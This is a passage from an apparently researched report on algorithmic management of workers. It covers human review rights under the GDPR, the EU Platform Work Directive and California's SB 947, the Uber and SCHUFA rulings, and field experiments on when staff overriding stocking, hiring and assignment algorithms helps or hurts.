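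Evasion can also serve a platform without any change to the software. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* summarises Cameron's 2024 research on ride-hailing drivers. Some drivers followed the app's suggestions, while others fed it false data. Both groups felt skilled and in control, which kept them working towards the platform's goals, much as Burawoy found in the factory he studied.

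### The people behind the settings

The platform managers' accounts suggest that people do direct these systems. One manager said that people at the company knew about a lot of fraud in 2015 and 2016 but did not care, because the business was growing. Platforms later set up teams to deal with fraud. These teams wanted stricter checks, while the heads of national businesses wanted more orders, and their performance targets conflicted. Lawyers and public affairs staff also helped decide which penalties the company could impose. One manager said the company first informed a courier, then gave a warning, then temporarily blocked the account, and finally closed it.

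A courier who is temporarily blocked may see only an automatic message. Several departments argued over how strict the rule behind that message should be, and any of them might have produced a different result. More people share control than the courier can see, but they all work for the same company and few of them will ever deal with her case.

Platforms treat strikes differently from hidden evasion. One manager said that no algorithm could solve a strike, because riders had decided to withdraw their labour for a reason that the company needed to understand. Some platforms hold talks with unions or other representatives. They also use software that removes restaurants from the app when there are too few riders, so that fewer customers order meals that nobody will deliver. One platform stopped updating its code during strikes, in case something broke and newspapers credited the strikers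 with bringing the service down.

One manager estimated the loss from a strike before Valentine's Day at about 13,000 and called it "peanuts", but added that strikes could hurt the company's reputation with investors. Dasgupta and colleagues think open protest is more likely than secret gaming to win concessions. This seems plausible, since a company can't negotiate with people it is still trying to identify, but 17 managers' recollections do not show how often protests succeeded.

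### Middle managers who have to look automated

Software can also put pressure on managers. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026) describes interviews with 50 middle managers over eight months, beginning in spring 2025. Senior leaders could track how actively teams used AI tools, and the managers felt they had to show daily use whether or not it helped. When an AI tool failed to produce a coherent draft, some wrote the document themselves and pretended the tool had written it. They did not want to complain because few other jobs were available.

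These managers kept authority over how to do the work, but they had to hide it. Their executives saw frequent use and good documents, so they could reasonably conclude that the tool was working. The managers then got less time for the next task because their own effort had made the tool look productive. Like the warehouse managers who allegedly hid hours, they influenced headquarters by changing what it knew, but this made further demands more likely.

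Enriquez published these findings in an opinion article and did not explain how she chose the managers, who are not a representative sample. They mostly described pressure to use AI in their own work, which is different from having software decide their subordinates' shifts. The interviews are not enough to refute the OECD survey, in which most managers using algorithmic tools said their decisions had improved. But they are a reason to treat such answers with caution, since people who feel obliged to praise a tool at work might also praise it to an interviewer. They also suggest that records of AI use may overstate how much work and how many decisions a company has handed over to AI.

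Enriquez's most vivid example of a person trapped by a system comes from her earlier research on gig workers. In 2019 an Amazon driver received a delivery route with no way in or out. He could deliver the package only by ignoring the route, which would put an automatic mark on his file. Over the next week other drivers posted nearly a hundred similar problems. The company relied on drivers to correct the software's mistakes but penalised them for doing so.

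### From the official to the system designer

The same question arises in public agencies about officials who decide on benefits, fines and taxes. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed the Dutch agency that awarded student grants. Its officials once had enormous discretion. They telephoned students to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They sometimes gave a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

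Political scientists call officials who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion street-level bureaucrats. The agency that Bovens and Zouridis studied began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first only to store information and print decisions. As computers took over more steps, the agency had to standardise how it assessed applicants. Bovens and Zouridis call the next stage a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials enter a citizen's details into fixed forms and follow decision trees on a computer. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides most cases, and the people who design it have the discretion that officials used to have.

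For example, a designer might decide what the program should do when a shopkeeper's accounts are missing. It could assume no income, use last year's figure, or send the case to an official. Officials used to make this choice for one family at a time, but the designer makes it once for all of them, like whoever sets the weights in a dispatch program. This concentrates discretion, even though the agency's legal power to award grants has not changed.

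Computers and the growth of the grant scheme both reduced officials' discretion. An agency with many more applicants would have needed more uniform rules even if officials had kept working on paper. The change did not hurt every applicant. Women who got less because they could sew would presumably have preferred a fixed rule.

### A child benefit decision

Zouridis and Bovens returned to the subject with a colleague eighteen years later. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, describe how the Netherlands pays child benefit, which goes to parents of children under 18:

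1. The municipality registers the birth, and the child's details enter a database of personal records.
2. The Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays the benefit, automatically receives these details, and its system prepares an application.
3. The parents check the application.
4. The computer decides most cases, and officials decide the others.
5. The system changes the amount when the child turns 6 and 12, and passes the result to another agency that may pay a means-tested supplement.

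In 2014 the computer decided 77% of cases. Officials handled the remaining 23%, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the case had an international aspect and the database lacked enough information. They had real decisions to make, but the flagging rules determined which cases reached them. If the designers had changed those rules to flag fewer cases, officials would have decided fewer cases, even though their formal powers stayed the same.

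Several other people could change a family's outcome. Parents could correct the application, and a municipal clerk who entered the wrong date of birth could alter the payment without handling a benefit claim. Lawmakers set the conditions and sometimes adapted the law to suit the software. A judge could review a decision on appeal, though the detailed rules that automation requires left judges less discretion. Parents received later decisions, such as the one made when a child turned 6, only if they asked for them, which made mistakes harder to notice.

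The 77% does not measure how much discretion moved from officials to designers. Entitlement to child benefit depends mainly on facts such as the child's age, so officials probably never had as much discretion as those who awarded student grants. Automating a fifth of the decisions in a complicated scheme could take away more judgement than automating every decision in a simple one.

Errors may also be harder to correct when agencies rely on one another's decisions. Computers decided about 90% of the 11 million Dutch tax returns submitted each year, and the resulting income figures went into a national database that other agencies used for means-tested payments. An official at one of those agencies who saw that a family's recorded income was wrong might still have to send the family to the tax authority.

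### Discretion that officials keep to themselves

Later research has only partly confirmed that discretion moves to system designers. Zouridis and colleagues cite a study of inspectors who acted strategically to protect some of their discretion when computer systems limited their choices. Jorna and Wagenaar found that operational staff in system-level bureaucracies could still interpret rules and make choices. Their discretion had become hidden rather than moving to the designers.

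Zouridis and colleagues report that officials can still influence individual cases where the law is complicated, because someone often has to turn a person's circumstances into data. Suppose a form asks whether a student's parents are unwilling to contribute to the cost of studying. The software applies the rule to the answer, but an official who has spoken to the family decides whether a father who has stopped returning calls counts as unwilling. She may also know which answer produces a grant. However, Zouridis and colleagues add that citizens increasingly fill in the forms themselves.

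An informal exception of this kind can help someone whose case the rules did not foresee, but it can also favour a claimant the official likes, as the old system did. Hidden discretion is harder to check because superiors, who once read and signed each decision, now see mainly production figures. Managers may then believe that decisions are uniform when they still depend on which official entered the answers.

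System designers have not always been under close control either. According to Zouridis and colleagues, teams of engineers now continually propose small applications and links between systems. The engineers' discretion seems to have grown since 2000. Managers must formally approve each change, but they may be unable to judge its effects on individual cases.

### Who gets into a field study

A few dozen interviews can establish that a practice exists and explain how it works, but they cannot show how common it is. The choice of interviewees may also make a practice look more common than it is. Cheon found the warehouse workers in communities where people exchange tricks, so they probably knew more tricks than the average employee. Dasgupta and colleagues invited 89 managers to connect on LinkedIn. Of the 73 who accepted, nine agreed to an interview, and the researchers found the other eight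 participants through personal contacts and referrals. Managers who were proud of how their company had dealt with evasion may have been more willing to talk.

Workers also differ in how much control they can regain. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* criticises earlier research for assuming that all workers can resist in the same ways. In the warehouse, a worker needed a printer to scan barcodes without walking, and a friendly manager helped when the system made a mistake. A worker without a printer or a friendly manager could have much less control over her day under the same software.

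Company records could supply some of the missing numbers, such as how many pauses Amazon's managers excused and whether they excused some workers more than others. But the records look normal when a worker tricks the system, because it cannot distinguish a barcode on a shelf from a printed copy. Researchers would need to compare the records with what they saw on the warehouse floor.

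## Court cases and legal rights to human review

Researchers usually see a company's records only with its permission, but a court can order the company to explain who made a decision. Court rulings are therefore good evidence of who really had authority in a particular case, but not of how companies usually behave, because people tend to sue over the worst decisions and judges rule on what each side proved.

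Uber disputed claims that its software deactivated drivers automatically, and in 2023 a Dutch court examined how much the company's human reviewers had actually done.

### Uber's human reviewers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three linked judgments on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* and summaries by WageIndicator, which collects rulings on platform work, describe who sued. All the drivers were asking for information:

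- Four Uber drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, asked about the closure of their accounts for alleged fraud.
- Six British Uber drivers asked how the company matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated their average ratings.
- A group of British Ola drivers asked about their "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles", and how Ola allocated rides.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. The court therefore had to decide whether anyone at Uber had taken a real part in closing the accounts.

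Uber said that its staff had reviewed the software's findings. The lower court accepted this, but the appeal court did not. According to Fountain Court, the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the drivers, the judges found the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that there was no personal contact with the drivers, although the closures cost them a significant part of their income.

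A reviewer who never speaks to the driver probably has no information that the system lacks. Suppose the software flags a driver for taking unusually long routes. He might have had a broken phone or a passenger who kept changing her mind, but a reviewer who sees only Uber's trip data can confirm that the routes were long without being able to find out why.

The judgment does not show that the drivers were innocent, or that Uber's reviewers never cleared anyone. Uber could have made a stronger case with figures on how often its reviewers overruled the software. If they had restored a third of the flagged accounts, for example, their work would have been hard to call symbolic.

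The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that, besides deactivation, the court found that assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores met the legal test for automated decision-making. Thousands of automatic ride assignments together largely determine what a driver earns, even though each one makes little difference.

The court largely granted the drivers' requests, according to Metikoš's commentary on the rulings, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), but getting the information was harder. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

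A newer Dutch case, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, is about more than information. A foundation claims that Uber breaks the law by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human involvement. This is so far only one side's claim, but if the foundation won, Uber would have to involve people in these decisions or find a legal exception that covers them.

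### When a score counts as the decision

Uber both wrote the software and closed the accounts. In many other cases, one company produces a score and another acts on it, and each can then say that the other made the decision.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks. It could argue that it only supplied information and that the banks made the lending decisions.

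Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out three conditions for the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to apply: there must be a decision about an individual, automated processing alone must produce it, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, but it was harder to determine whether a score counted as a decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that the judges relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The score would still count as a decision if a bank employee signed the refusal.

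This brings the law closer to recognizing who actually decides, but the refusal rate alone can mislead. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applicants with poor scores and refuse 980 of them. The first approves 20 people whom a director knows personally and refuses the rest on their scores alone. The second examines every applicant's accounts and approves the 20 whose scores were wrong. The refusal rates are the same, but only the second bank checks whether the scores are right, so a court would need to know how each bank chose its 20 exceptions.

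Banks can also have some control. SCHUFA controls how applicants rank, but a bank that sets its own minimum score decides how many to accept, and it can change thousands of outcomes by moving that minimum.

The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells employers scores rating job applicants or the reliability of their staff. If managers nearly always follow the scores, the supplier may be making automated decisions in the legal sense, even though it doesn't employ the people it scores. It would then owe them an explanation, which seems sensible because the managers may not know how the supplier calculated the scores.

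### What the laws protect

Rules on human involvement can guarantee that a person signs off on a decision, that she has the power to change the outcome, or that workers have a say in how the system is designed. The main European and Californian rules differ in how much of this they cover.

| Law | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 | What a person must do | Workers' say in the design |
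|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone whom a fully automated decision significantly affects | In force since 2018 | Reconsider the decision on request, where the law allows automation | None |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms in the EU | Four states met the deadline of 2 December | Decide on account closures, and review other important decisions on request | Platforms must consult workers' representatives |
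| AI Act, employment rules | Workers and applicants subject to high-risk AI | Postponed to December 2027 | Oversee the system, with authority to override it | Employers must inform workers |
| Quality Jobs Act | Employees more generally | Commission proposal still awaited | Not settled | Not settled |
| California's SB 947 | Employees facing discipline or dismissal | Applies from 1 July 2027 | Corroborate the system's output or discard it | None directly |

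Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Companies may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

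Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person who does almost nothing. The Amsterdam and SCHUFA rulings make this harder, because judges can examine what the person did rather than accept a signature as proof of review. But Article 22 still deals with one decision at a time. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. For example, if a warehouse sets a target that few people can reach, even an honest reviewer will confirm that a worker missed it.

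### New rights for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive describes the reviewer's position in much more detail. Platforms must give the people who oversee their systems enough training and the authority to override automated decisions. Platforms also may not dismiss or punish them for overriding those decisions, a protection the telecommunications salespeople did not have.

A human must also make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Of the European rules adopted so far, these come closest to protecting reviewers' power to change an outcome. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers use that power.

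The directive also treats control by software as evidence of employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that these facts include automated monitoring and decision-making, whatever the contract says. A platform's own dispatch records may therefore be evidence that its couriers are employees.

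Most governments missed the deadline for writing these rules into national law. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as ready, and eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), which draws on reporting by EUobserver, adds Lithuania to the countries that were ready by 2 December. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive.

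The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until her country has written it into national law. A courier in Berlin who lost her account on 3 December could still use Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly, but not yet the directive's stronger rules about who must decide and how quickly the platform must answer.

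According to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, was not especially alarmed by the delay. She was more concerned that some countries would use the new legislation to weaken existing protections, and saw a serious risk of this in the Czech Republic. The European Commission can take governments to court for such delays. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a separate directive on whistleblowers.

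### Employees outside the platforms

Most people who get their work assignments from software are ordinary employees, and the directive covers them only if they work through a platform. The AI Act will help some of them. It classifies AI used for hiring, promotion, dismissal, monitoring and some kinds of task allocation as high-risk, and employers who use it will have to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it.

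The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027, according to the employment law firm Littler (2026). Aloisi and De Stefano add that the act does not cover systems outside its definition of AI. It might therefore not cover a fixed rule that cuts a worker's shifts after three late arrivals.

The Quality Jobs Act could fill this gap. The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU's push* reports that the Commission consulted employers and unions until 28 September 2026 on ideas such as openness about automated decisions and limits on excessive monitoring. The proposal was still unpublished on 1 December, according to EFBWW, the European federation of building workers' unions. Castania's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità* also says the Commission was preparing to present it that month. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text,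 so employees won't be able to rely on it for some time.

### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed SB 7, a bill on automated management, in September 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the bill would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and job assignments, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. Employers would usually have had to tell workers about a system before using it.

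Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) quotes his objection to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower law, SB 947, which covers only discipline and dismissal.

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces in full, bans employers from relying "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result. If the reviewer can't, or finds the result inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision.

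National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example of how human review could work. An AI system examines time cards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer opens the employee's file and sees that he was on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag to discipline him.

The reviewer succeeds here because she looks at information the system did not use. The statute does not require this, and it lets her corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system flags a worker for 45 minutes of inactivity that he spent carrying empty containers. The reviewer can confirm from the scanner log that he scanned nothing in that time. She may conclude that the output is misleading if she asks him what he was doing, but the law lists witness interviews only as one option.

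SB 947 therefore gives the reviewer a larger role than signing off on decisions, though a careless employer could reduce it to that. Much will depend on the word "primarily", which the law does not define, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes. An employer might say that a productivity score was only one of several things its manager considered. The law partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

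Successive drafts of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers removed protection for workers who are not employees and a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. By comparison, Uber owed more than €500,000 over two drivers.

### Cost, delay and trade secrets

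Employers have reasonable objections to some of these duties. If a proper review takes five minutes, the 200 assignments a dispatcher now approves in an hour would take 1,000 minutes to review, and the firm would need about 17 dispatchers to keep up. Customers would wait longer, and many assignments would be out of date before anyone approved them. By contrast, a firm that dismisses ten people a month could spend a full day reviewing each dismissal for much less money.

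This is a good argument for reserving individual review for serious decisions, as SB 947 does. It is a weaker argument for leaving routine assignments unreviewed, because their combined effect can matter as much to a driver as a dismissal. Examining the rule behind those assignments makes more sense than checking them one by one.

Delay can also be harmful in serious cases. A platform that suspects a driver of endangering passengers will want to block his account at once, but the directive requires a human to make the decision, even for a suspension. A large platform would probably need reviewers on duty day and night, which is expensive, but a company that already runs a 24-hour support line would struggle to argue that it is impossible.

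Uncertainty about the rules adds to the cost. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, based on the views of employment lawyers, warns that the directive's definition of a platform could cover businesses not usually considered platforms. In Littler's survey of nearly 500 European executives, lawyers and personnel managers, 93% had taken at least one step to prepare for the AI Act, but no single step had been taken by a majority. Demand for reviews may also grow, since 74% had seen more employees use AI to prepare complaints or legal claims.

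The trade secrets objection is strongest for fraud detection. Some couriers fake their GPS locations, and a platform that told them exactly which patterns trigger a warning would help them avoid it. Uber and Ola made a similar argument in Amsterdam. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that the judges rejected the claim that disclosure would weaken security and expose trade secrets. (Despite the title, the rulings were about data, not employment status.)

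A company can often explain a decision without publishing its whole method. For example, it could tell a driver which five trips looked fraudulent and why, so that he could respond, without disclosing the threshold for every warning. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain how it used a person's data to reach the result. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority or court examines the information and weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

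An earlier draft of California's SB 947 would have entitled workers to a copy of the last 12 months of their data, but the final law requires only a "meaningful, objective description" of it. An employee may learn that the system used her absences but not how much weight they carried.

### A say before the system arrives

Rights to individual review don't let a worker ask for a lower target or a different weight on travel time. The Platform Work Directive partly addresses this by requiring platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated systems or change them substantially. The representatives may bring in an expert, but the platform can still go ahead as planned after consulting them.

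Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence, and that collective bargaining should cover both its introduction and its design. SB 947 may encourage such bargaining indirectly, because a union can waive the law in a collective agreement only if the agreement itself protects workers from algorithmic management. An employer who wants the waiver therefore has to offer such protections in return.

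Bans on data collection can also preserve workers' control. The directive prohibits platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state, reading their private conversations or tracking them off duty. An employer that can't collect this information can't use it to set targets or penalties, so no reviewer has to correct those decisions afterwards.

German law gives employees a stronger position if they have elected a works council, a body that represents them within the firm. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can therefore bargain over what the software records and how managers may use that data, including for scheduling and dispatch systems that also track people.

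Employers may fear that such negotiations will make them lose the benefits of the software. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved the quality of jobs. This is encouraging, but three firms is a small sample. German managers are also used to negotiating with employees backed by legal rights, and consultation might achieve less where a company can ignore what workers say.

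Jobs can also improve without workers gaining control over the system. A firm might consult its staff and then improve training and breaks, but leave every target unchanged. The best evidence of control would be a list of the settings employees asked to change and the ones the firm changed.

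## Experiments on people who can overrule the system

The Platform Work Directive gives reviewers the power to override automated decisions, but a law cannot ensure that they use it well. Several companies have tested how staff use such a power, mostly in inventory decisions, where later sales help to show whether the employee's decision or the system's was better.

### Limited and unlimited overrides

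A Chinese retailer with some 4,000 products uses an AI system to decide how to restock its more than 59,000 smart vending machines. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 553 of the retailer's workers to one of three rules.

| What workers could do | Stock, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
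|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – |
| Override freely | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| Reduce the quantity of at most two products per machine | −1.28% | No loss |

With the limit, the company got about two-thirds of the reduction in stock without losing sales. Workers who could make only two cuts chose better products to cut.

An invented example shows why a limit can help. A worker wants to reduce the quantities of six products in one machine, but she is overconfident about some of the cuts. Each correct cut saves the company 1 yuan, and each mistaken one costs it 2 yuan in lost sales.

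| Chance that the cut is correct | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in yuan | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.80 | −1.10 |

The company can expect to lose 1.50 yuan if she makes all six cuts, but to gain 1.10 yuan if she makes only the two she is surest of. Limiting her to two cuts helps only if she can tell her good guesses from her bad ones. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found larger gains among experienced workers. The limit leaves her in control of two products per machine, but the company chose that number and could lower it.

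In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven stocking tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. In the vending experiment, gains were also larger for growing products.

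A program that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, but a merchant may know that mechanics have started asking for it. She is less likely to know anything useful about a part that has sold steadily for ten years. The retailer might therefore have done better to allow overrides only for newer products than to ban them all.

Hiring managers also seem to overrule good advice. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. According to an early version of the paper, the test reached the firms' 131 locations at different times. Managers who appeared to hire against its recommendations made worse hires, on average, than other managers with similar applicants.

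The managers who overruled the test were not chosen at random, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, they might have run branches where good workers soon left for better jobs. The finding still matters for the model by Athey and her co-authors, because a manager with the final say might study the applications carefully and still choose worse candidates.

People also differ greatly in how well they use an override. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% at least matched the algorithm.

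An organisation could give the right to override only to people who use it well. Zhao and colleagues simulated a personalised policy for the vending workers and estimated that it would raise the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but they did not test it in practice. Headquarters would then decide who could override the system, so its control would grow even if some workers got more freedom.

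### What the person knows and what she wants

Overrides seem to help the firm rather than hurt it only when the person has both information that the system lacks and a reason to use it for the firm's benefit.

Both conditions mattered in another study of a car-parts retailer, which Choi, Forker and colleagues describe in FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. The retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average store can hold only about 25,000. A predictive model recommends which parts to stock, and a few managers can override it.

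In one product category, the managers overrode about 48% of the recommendations. They made the right decision in 53% of all cases. In 38% they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in 10% they missed a chance to improve on it. These figures allow a rough reconstruction of what happened to every 100 recommendations. (Because of rounding, the total is 101.)

| | Recommendation was good | Recommendation needed changing |
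|---|---|---|
| Managers followed it | 43 | 10 |
| Managers overrode it | 38 | 10 |

The managers overrode 47% of the good recommendations and 50% of the bad ones, so they could hardly tell good recommendations from bad. These figures suggest that the retailer would have been right about 80% of the time if it had always followed the model. The true figure may be lower, because some of the 38 recommendations may have needed a change in the opposite direction from the one the manager made.

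Choi and her co-authors are more positive about the managers, because overrides improved decisions about new products and products with volatile demand. But the managers did not focus much on these cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise an override rate of 48% to only about 50%.

Some overrides reflected what store owners wanted. When managers overrode the model for company-owned stores, 7% of their changes were downward, such as not stocking a recommended part, compared with 37% for independently owned stores. The managers said that independent owners worried more about cash and regarded the model as a sales ploy. The managers had the right to decide, but the owners seem to have had some of the real authority. Choi and her co-authors count these downward changes as worse decisions because the parts would probably have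 sold, though an owner short of cash might reasonably disagree.

At Alibaba's warehouses, a program tells packers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so made packing slower. Sometimes a packer had more information than the program and found a better solution, perhaps after seeing that a coat would squash into a smaller space. At other times packers departed from the instructions because they were too complicated.

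Sun and colleagues then designed a program that accounted for these departures, and randomly assigned orders to the new program or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%. The packers had influenced the instructions without anyone consulting them. An override rate can therefore fall because the system has moved closer to what workers were already doing, rather than because workers have become more obedient.

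### Taking the assignment away from managers

Peru's environmental enforcement agency went further and removed some managers' decisions altogether. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied its unit for penalising firms, where team leaders had always chosen which legal analyst got which case. In 2023 an algorithm drew up case lists for all the analysts, who were randomly split into two groups. The agency gave 56 analysts their lists. For the other 39, it erased the lists and asked managers to assign the cases.

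The algorithm used data on how complex each case was, how long each stage should take and when the case would expire. It also spread the work evenly. It had no data on which analysts wrote well or were reliable under pressure. Team leaders knew some of this from working with them.

The experiment covered 1,405 cases. By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44.1% of the cases that managers assigned and 37.8% of those that the algorithm assigned. The gap was 5 percentage points after Ferreira and Cermeño León adjusted for differences between analysts and cases. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence. When they adjusted only for economic sector, the gap was 4.3 points and could easily have been due to chance.

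The probable explanation is that managers gave difficult cases to people who could handle them. When managers assigned cases, experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex one, compared with only 3 points under the algorithm. The algorithm also delayed complex cases much more than simple ones, although the evidence for this is again weak. Fines and appeals were similar in both groups, so there is no sign that managers gained speed by accepting careless work.

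The experiment may overstate how well the managers perform, because they had fewer analysts to consider than usual. The agency also cancelled 7 of the 46 lists in the managers' group, compared with 2 of the 58 in the algorithm's group.

A milder use of the software had better results. The agency displayed suggested completion dates on randomly chosen cases, which raised on-time completion by about 4 points. Analysts whose managers still assigned the cases got most of the benefit. Ferreira and Cermeño León did not test a version in which managers could override the algorithm's lists. Such a test would show whether managers need to assign every case or only reassign a few complex ones.

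In an Alibaba warehouse, by contrast, algorithmic assignment seemed to make people more productive. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) compared pickers who received their lists from an algorithm with pickers who received them from a person. The experiment involved 50 workers over 15 days (Olin Blog, 2021). Workers thought the algorithm was fairer, and those who got their tasks from it were 15.56% to 17.86% more efficient (Delve, *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*).

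The two results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. In Peru, the algorithm changed which cases an analyst received. Ferreira and Cermeño León also looked for a benefit from fairer workloads there and found none. Bai and colleagues attribute their result to how the firm presented the assignment, and write that people work more productively when the process is "seemingly driven by an algorithm" (quoted in UCLA Anderson Review).

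If presentation has this effect, a firm could get more work out of its staff by attributing managers' decisions to an algorithm. Workers would then be wrong about who was deciding and less likely to complain to the person who could change the assignment. The experiment covered only 50 workers in one warehouse for 15 days, so it doesn't show that the effect would occur elsewhere or last longer.

### Why companies restrict overrides

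A retailer that loses almost 6% of its profitability to overrides has a reason to restrict them. Amazon has considered doing so in its warehouses, according to internal documents that Business Insider saw in 2026. The company was testing software that checks staffing every few minutes and recommends moving workers between areas. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) reports that Amazon expected the software to save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year.

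Some managers bypassed the software. They complained that it cut staff after a brief dip in packages and took people away from urgent work. One asked whether it took into account that a tall, heavy colleague was much better at chasing packages than a small woman of 67. The Peruvian team leaders seem to have used this sort of knowledge.

When the pilot forced managers to comply, one asked for this to stop and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to switch off enforcement temporarily, according to newmoney's *Amazon*. The manager had considerable authority at that moment, but it depended on the product manager's willingness to help. One planning document states that "hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026". Amazon replied that this was an early document, that the company was testing the tools at only a few American sites, and that managers still made the final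 staffing decisions.

El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* quotes another document's argument that Amazon cannot properly measure an algorithm's accuracy without controlling whether people follow it. This is partly right, because if a manager ignores a recommendation to move five people, nobody learns what would have happened if they had moved. But Amazon could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and leave managers free to overrule them on the others. It would then learn how good both its managers and the software are.

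People can also keep the formal right to override a system but lose most of their real authority to do so, without any change to the software. In 2019, Amazon executives told managers at one warehouse to rely on staffing recommendations from a program called AutoFlow. The managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but executives mostly discouraged them from doing so, BloombergQuint reports. The head of the shipping department recalled the early message as "let the train run into the wall", so that the software's developers could learn from the failures.

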